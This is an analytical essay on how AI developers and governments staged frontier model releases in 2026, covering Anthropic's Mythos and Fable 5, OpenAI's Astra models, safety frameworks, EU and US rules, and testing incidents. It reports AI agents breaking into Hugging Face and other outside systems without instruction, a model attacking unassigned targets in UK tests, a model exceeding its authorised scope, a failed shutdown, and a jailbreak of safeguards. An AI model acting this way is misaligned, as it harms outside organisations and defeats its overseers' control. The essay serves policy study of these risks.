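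The low share of fixes matters for staging because the head start helps defenders only if they repair the software before attackers get a comparable model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to judge its claims, and he disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The patched examples partly address these objections by showing that Mythos can find real flaws, but they don't show how it compares with other models.

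The count of vulnerabilities is also evidence about benefits, and would support giving the model to more defenders. But to decide on general release, Anthropic needed to know how often its safeguards would stop a hostile user, and it could learn little about that from a programme of banks and software companies. Anthropic had planned for this by testing new safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model first.

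### From 50 organisations to general use

On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Most provide critical infrastructure, and Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic made the decision to expand itself, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new participants. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the choice was sound.

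Anthropic did state that general access, the next stage, would require "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber abilities. It added that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. One week later it released a successor in two forms. In the system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic described Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

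The two announcements look inconsistent, most likely because Anthropic relaxed its demand for precision. In June it had wanted safeguards that were strong but also precise enough to let legitimate security work through. Blocking whole categories of tasks can be a strong safeguard without being precise, but it hinders honest security researchers. In October the company expanded a programme for these researchers, with three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing members into the tier called Specialized Access.

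Critics accused Anthropic of breaking the reporting part of its own policy, which requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it deploys a model significantly more capable than the last one it reported on. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed this duty. Anthropic counted the model as deployed when it was announced on 7 April, but many partners had already been using it for several weeks. The dispute is over whether giving only partners access counts as deployment. Staged releases need a clear answer, because otherwise a developer can postpone its duties by not calling the first stage a deployment.

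Anthropic decided whether to halt its releases until the US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Anthropic was already using the model during part of that time. An early version entered internal use on 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, and Anthropic's risk report described heavy use for coding and data generation.

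### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 more closely followed a written framework, the company's Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities by level. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

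On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached Critical, and paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported. The framework thus had an effect before the company was certain, as a precautionary rule should. Later that month OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Until 28 August it kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

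On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, the first for any of its models. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access over the coming days. Critical is the highest risk level in the framework, but it limited the abilities available to the public rather than preventing a public release. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capability to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards over time through a programme called Daybreak.

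Astra therefore had two sequences of stages. The sequence for ordinary users was so short that the first group could hardly have produced evidence before the second got access. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations might not show up in a few days of use by a few organisations, and if it did, someone would still have to notice and report it. This sequence was probably useful mainly for catching technical breakdowns. The sequence for cyber abilities is the real safety measure, and its restriction on access depends on whether the model's refusals hold when people try to get around them.

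The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported. Because the filters were off, these rates do not apply to the product that the public received, but they show how much OpenAI's case for release depended on the filters. The institute reported the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

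OpenAI made the decision at each of these gates, although federal officials also reviewed the model. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, OpenAI could cite a rule it had published beforehand. But the rule required safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk, and OpenAI judged what was sufficient.

### A gate that held: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised these concerns.

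This is good evidence that a company can hold back a finished product when no law requires it to, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that broke out of test environments, so another incident would have been very damaging. It also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and a company with no current product would have given up more by waiting. OpenAI did not publish a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority, so nobody outside the company can tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or what it would have to achieve to be released.

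### A gate that moved: Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, tied the development of stronger models to the company's existing safeguards. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that under the new terms, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provided for risk reports, external review of them and a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

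A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the strongest models will come from less careful companies, and the public may be no safer. But every company can use the same argument. If three developers are within two months of one another and each promises to pause only if it has a clear lead, none of them has to pause, however dangerous the models become.

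*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this problem across the industry. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall everywhere at once. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

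The study predates Anthropic's February policy and covers what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company may also score badly when measured against nuclear power partly because its field is young. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted all the best practices already found among the twelve. The field's youth cannot explain the gap between 18 and 54 per cent, since at least one competitor had already adopted each of those practices.

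Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the most damaging result for a staged release. Without a defined limit, staff have nothing to compare test results with, even after weeks of testing, so the decision depends on whoever is in charge at the time.

### The release pause of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back voluntarily. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation to slow the development of the strongest models and listed steps the company had taken voluntarily. News reports conflated several of these steps. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens with a six-week delay to the latest model's release, but the passage it quotes from the essay is about something else.

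Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause lasts until the classifiers improve and has delayed some launches. He gave no end date. Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

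In a separate decision, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions, and to protect its weights against theft. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes the two decisions and adds that smaller-scale research continues.

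The release pause, as Amodei worded it, covers only general release, so Anthropic could still offer a new model to trusted partners, as it did with Mythos. Existing models stay on sale. According to Tech Trenches, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, so either the pause began after that date or Anthropic did not count these updates as new frontier models.

Tech Trenches mainly objects that outsiders cannot verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Before listing its shares in November, however, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes some delay believable, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. But this evidence concerns training and does not help anyone check the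 pause on releases.

Estimates of what the training delay achieves differ widely. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The two are measuring different effects. A six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead but hardly change when the world gets a dangerous model, because research continues in the meantime.

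The episode shows that a company can pause without having promised to. But since February, employees, customers and regulators have no longer been able to cite a written commitment as grounds for saying that a pause is due.

### Europe: duties with a power to withdraw

Lawmakers have begun to turn company frameworks into legal duties. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail that the Act lacks on how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

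Signatories must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They define in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and commit to going ahead with a model only if its risks fall within those levels. They also send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally before the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, which makes the report close to a safety case.

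The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the company can launch without waiting for an answer. The Commission's powers over these models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026, mostly apply after launch. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

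The European Commission can therefore stop a release, though usually only after it has started. That may be enough for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access the same day. If the weights have been published, as GPT-2's were, a recall would come too late. The Commission also has to find and substantiate a serious risk in a model that its developer understands far better.

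### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It places the most duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, reducing them, and taking both the assessments and the reductions into account when it decides whether to deploy a model. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger to life.

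The law does not let any California official block a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what legally counts as a violation. A court could recognise a breach of a promise to have outside experts test every new model before launch, but a promise to "consider" outside testing "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

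The company may also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that finds outside testing inconvenient can therefore delete the requirement, publish its reasons and launch without breaking the law. Its reputation would suffer, as Anthropic's did in February, and critics could scrutinise the published reasons. But the law penalises a company for breaking a strict framework, and not for writing a loose one from the start.

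New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the deployment of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. This goal-based rule could have held back a launch, although a developer and a court could have disagreed about what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

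The final version of New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a dedicated state oversight office and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York can punish a company for departing from its framework but cannot stop the release. Illinois' SB 315, like the California and New York laws, makes a company's own framework a source of legal duties.

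These penalties are much smaller than the European ones. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion in the EU. If launching a month early brought in €500 million of extra revenue, a $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision, while the maximum EU fine would be three times the extra revenue.

### Proposals for a power to block

Amodei now wants US law to require more than publication. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he proposes that the government should be able to block commercial releases, training and internal use if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public, with a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgement calls under any process, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature to settle them.

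Anthropic had recently been promoting a much weaker version. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill the company circulated in Congress would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic official said the company would revise that part. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the November essay in which Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

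No inspector could measure the draft's figures before a launch, although they look like a prescriptive rule. Officials would have to forecast how many people a model might hurt and persuade a judge that the harm was imminent. They would have found this difficult in April 2026 even with Mythos Preview. Anthropic could show thousands of vulnerabilities, but could not have said which ones an attacker would use, or when.

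## US government review before release

Congress has not passed a law on when a company may release a frontier model. The federal government has reviewed some models before release under a voluntary arrangement, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. Ten days later, his administration used export controls, a much older power, against a model that was already on sale. Since then, companies deciding whether to cooperate with the voluntary review have had to consider that the government can also use export controls, which are compulsory.

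### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. Section 3, which covers the release of new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a test and a procedure for using it.

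Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not meet it.

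Under clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. The developer may have no other way to find out, because the benchmark is classified.

The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. A draft from May had 90 days. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gives access for only two days is still within the terms. The period also ends when the first partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum wait between their access and public release. A company that gave the government access on 1 March could give the model to partners on 31 March and release it to the public on 1 April.

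The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. Anthropic itself had chosen the launch partners for Project Glasswing. Under section 2 of the order, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The section also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry confirm software flaws and decide which patches come first. This might be needed because, during Glasswing, patching lagged far behind the discovery of flaws.

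Clause (c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. If NSA testers found on day 12 that a model could break into the control systems of power stations, they could warn the company and urge it to wait, but section 3 would not let them forbid the release. Of the seven parts of a trial rule, the section includes evidence gathering and a limited first stage, but it lacks a gate at which an official can refuse and a power to stop.

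Clause (c) gives developers only limited protection, however, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. It also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that disputes a designation cannot sue under the order.

### Export controls on Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer but kept its other models available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of US export control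 powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

Export controls usually restrict goods and technology leaving the country. They also cover "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country, so a directive about exports could affect an Indian software engineer working in California.

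Anthropic could not easily comply by cutting off only some of its customers. Many businesses build its models into their own software, so a request may come from someone Anthropic has never dealt with and whose nationality it does not know. Switching the models off for everyone was the surest way to comply, but it also cut off American companies that the directive did not target, including any whose products called Fable 5 automatically.

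Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in cybersecurity. The company described the problem as narrow, said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that removed them completely would have given the public access to Mythos 5. A narrow jailbreak might have unlocked only a few tasks that other models could already do, and outsiders could not tell which kind this was.

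Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit the danger, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The directive targeted foreigners because export law deals with foreign access. It stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic shut down the whole service, which by the company's account the directive did not require.

The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models, and access began returning on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 19-day suspension showed that the US government can get a model withdrawn within days of its launch. The Commerce Department adapted a trade power to do this, whereas the European Commission has a similar power under a law written for AI models. Anthropic said it did not know the detailed case against it.

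### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

The administration next intervened before a launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand.

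The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the concern was again cybersecurity. The framework that section 3 calls for did not exist yet, as it was not due until 1 August. Section 3 also describes a milder arrangement, in which a developer and the government choose partners together. During the GPT-5.6 preview, a bank that wanted early access needed approval from both OpenAI and the government, which was close to a permit system.

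OpenAI could legally have declined the request. But the Commerce Department had issued its directive to Anthropic only 12 days earlier, and Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might bring a similar directive, and a few weeks of restricted sales would have seemed less harmful. Companies therefore have less freedom to refuse in practice than the word "voluntary" in the executive order suggests.

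OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 15 days after Altman spoke to staff. That gave the chosen partners a short head start. In two weeks, a bank could scan its own code and repair the worst flaws, but it would have to wait for suppliers to fix any flaws it found in software it had bought. The preview was also too short to reveal much about rare failures, as was Astra's first stage later that year.

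### Astra and the British testers

Federal officials also reviewed GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began its staged release on 3 September. The White House had briefed companies on the new framework 30 days earlier, on 4 August, so there was time for a full-length review. OpenAI's August warning about the model's cyber abilities was an obvious reason for one.

The UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on Astra, so anyone can dispute them and other experts may find mistakes. A classified benchmark removes this ordinary check on a testing body, because only the government and the company can dispute the score.

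The White House also asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US testing was finished. An American security agency might well want to be the first to know what a powerful hacking tool can do. If a company has already set its launch date, however, a longer American review leaves less time for British testing. For example, if a model were ready on 1 September and due to launch on 30 September, a 20-day American review would leave the institute ten days. A company that wanted both reviews in full would have to delay the launch or release the model before the British results arrived.

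The two sets of testers may also look for different things. The executive order limits its benchmark to cyber capabilities, while the British tests of Astra examined whether the model attacked targets that nobody had assigned to it. Whether a model does this depends on its behavior as well as its capabilities, so a score for hacking skill would not show it.

### A framework outsiders cannot read

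On 3 August an official confirmed to reporters that the administration had finished the framework on time but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing on 4 August, although observers expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way. The White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the text. On 10 September, a week after Astra's release began, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it.

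An essay in Homeland Security News Wire, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, says the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use, who the trusted partners are or how officials reach their conclusions. Its main argument is that people want a government evaluation as a second opinion on the developer's claims, but can rely on it only if they know who gave it and on what basis.

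The essay also argues that published evaluations would help establish who was at fault when something goes wrong. If something goes wrong after a hospital deploys a model, for example, an evaluation would help the hospital work out whether it had set the system up badly or the model had a flaw that testers had missed. Secrecy also invites suspicion. If a model passes, rivals may suspect that its developer has friends in the White House, and if the government acts against a model, as it did with Fable 5, they may suspect that the developer has enemies there.

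Under the order, the review is meant to tell the government early about dangerous capabilities and give defenders a head start. The arguments above assume instead that it is meant to reassure the public. A secret review can serve both of the order's purposes. Secrecy may even improve the test, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them. If the tasks were public, a hostile state could also learn from them which attacks the NSA considers feasible. The White House had said little in public to defend its choice, so this case for secrecy is based mainly on the text of the order.

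The Homeland Security News Wire essay opposes complete secrecy but accepts that officials should withhold details that could help an attacker. It argues that restrictions should be narrow and that officials should publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria.

Publishing the procedures while keeping the test tasks secret is sensible for most of the framework. A company could read how to submit a model, how long the review takes, what happens to its data and how to contest a finding. The exact threshold is harder to publish. If developers knew it was a score of 70, they could aim for 69, and a foreign government could infer what level of attack the NSA finds difficult to defend against.

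Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Semafor raised the related problem that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

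A 30-person company that plans to publish the weights of a model with strong coding skills may not know whether the model is near the threshold, whom to contact or how much access it would have to provide. It also faces the greatest risk from a mistake, because it cannot recall published weights if officials warn of a danger after launch.

The large developers have mixed interests. Confidentiality protects their trade secrets, and private briefings give them an advantage over smaller rivals. But Anthropic complained that it had no detailed written case to answer over Fable 5, and outside critics say something very similar. Amodei later proposed a federal blocking power with a defined process, which would meet that complaint. A developer might sensibly prefer a stronger power with known rules to a weaker one that officials can add to without warning.

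### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with the president, the White House Accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies made four commitments: to introduce robust internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, set up internal teams for this work, cooperate with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

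All four are management duties, and none sets a level of safety that a model must meet. They also shift part of the review from the government to auditors the companies hire. An auditor can look at dangers other than hacking and can stay with a company all year, while the NSA has only 30 days. But the company can replace an auditor who becomes inconvenient, unless the terms of the appointment prevent it.

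Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as wanting the public to know that the government was "requiring" AI companies to address harms. Trump had put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). Clayton's immediate priority was incident reporting, and the task force was considering whether to make it mandatory.

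The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president. Its remit includes standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or serve as public relations.

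### What followed in November

On 4 November Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, promised at a conference that the task force would publish all the federal laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times article *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He said the aim was to give Americans confidence in the companies. Otherwise, he expected Congress's "535 legislators" to write a law that could "kill the industry". The task force does not appear to have published the list that month.

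After the Fable 5 case, a developer needs to know which existing powers the government thinks it can use against a model. Publishing a list of those powers might have met that need without revealing any part of the NSA's test.

The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. The group coordinates the department's investigations and lawsuits involving AI and develops guidance on how to judge companies' compliance, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department issued the guidance on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that prosecutors will use it to assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, and that officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing.

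This may give voluntary promises some indirect legal weight. If prosecutors investigated a company after its agents broke into a hospital's network, they would probably judge it more harshly if it had promised to hire an auditor and never did. But that review would come after the harm, and the prosecutors' guidance gives nobody authority over the release.

The midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, could change more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several proposals for the new session. Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and to require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic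 risks. That would give the government the power that clause (c) of the executive order disclaims, but any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The deadlines set on 3 December

On 3 December, task force members met representatives of the companies that signed the Accord, and the White House announced dates for carrying it out. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the Accord "nonbinding". The terms below come from the White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

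| Date | What the companies agreed to | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Whether each company names an auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, partly to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for these controls in place | The standards, if the companies publish them |
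| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it |

The dates are an improvement on the companies' September promises, which covered the same general things but gave no dates. In early January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, which would embarrass any company without one. The second commitment also responds to incidents that summer, when agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems during tests.

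The statement is much more specific about the timetable than about the minimum standards, which it does not define. Because the standards are internal, six companies could each adopt a different minimum. One might require a person to approve every action an agent takes outside the company's network, while another might only log those actions and read the log once a week. Both could report on 31 January that they had standards in place.

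The timetable is also not tied to the companies' release dates. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and launch a new model on 4 January, before the auditor had examined anything. Even if the auditor found the model unsafe a week before launch, none of the four commitments would require the company to delay the release.

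## Testing and internal use before release

Most rules for AI developers take effect when a model is released. California and New York count a model as deployed once a third party can use it, and the developer's public report is due then. The 30 days for federal review under Executive Order 14409 are counted back from the first release to partners. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this pattern to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the risks come from use outside the company. These assumptions suit a product such as a toaster, which can't harm people outside the company while it is being tested. But in 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations not involved in the tests.

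### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No one had told the agents to do this. According to Fortune (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report, related activity began in May, and the main attack started on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July.

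The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to The Record, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Its security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with frontier AI models, but the models' safety filters interfered. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. The agents had also interacted with other services, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had promised to notify those services' owners directly.

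A deadline for notifying victims would have helped Hugging Face very little, because OpenAI came forward about a day after it found the evidence. Most of the delay came earlier, in the 11 days between the start of the main attack and the alert. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. Supervision and the limit on exposure were therefore the parts of a trial rule that were missing or failed. AFP reported that nearly 700 agents took part. If OpenAI had been allowed to run only 20 until someone confirmed that the test was sealed off, the same fault would probably have done much less damage.

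### Three organisations and a health portal

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The tests lacked an effective entry condition, such as requiring someone outside the test team to confirm that the agents could not reach real systems. If Anthropic learned of the April events only in July, it had not supervised the tests closely enough, and if it knew earlier, it had no fixed deadline for telling the victims.

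In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this on 23 September, according to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI disclosed further incidents at US federal agencies days later. A statistics portal is less sensitive than patient records, but its operators still need prompt notice so that they can check for altered figures. Under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, incident reports go to public authorities, but neither sets a deadline for telling the operator of the affected system.

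On 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed during an OpenAI training run, and the model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If most of the 17,000 events at Hugging Face fell within the three days of the attack's peak, the agents there produced roughly 240 an hour, or several hundred in two hours. OpenAI would have passed an inspection that covered only whether it had an automatic stop. A better rule would require the developer to trigger the stop before the run and record how long it takes.

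Reporting duties also need a threshold. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped acceptable bounds. Many of these may have affected nobody outside the companies, and a regulator that received reports of them all would struggle to find the serious ones.

California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for "critical safety incidents". Most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody could qualify only under that category, and a developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

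### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Companies also use unreleased models in their own work, a practice known as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper point out that these models often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and may have permissions that no customer gets, such as starting training runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how Anthropic uses its own models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Staff using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

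The first gap Kwon and Casper identify is unclear scope. The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes internal deployment in the EU, but a model used only in San Francisco may fall outside it. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company could let 50 engineers use a model for three months and classify that use as development.

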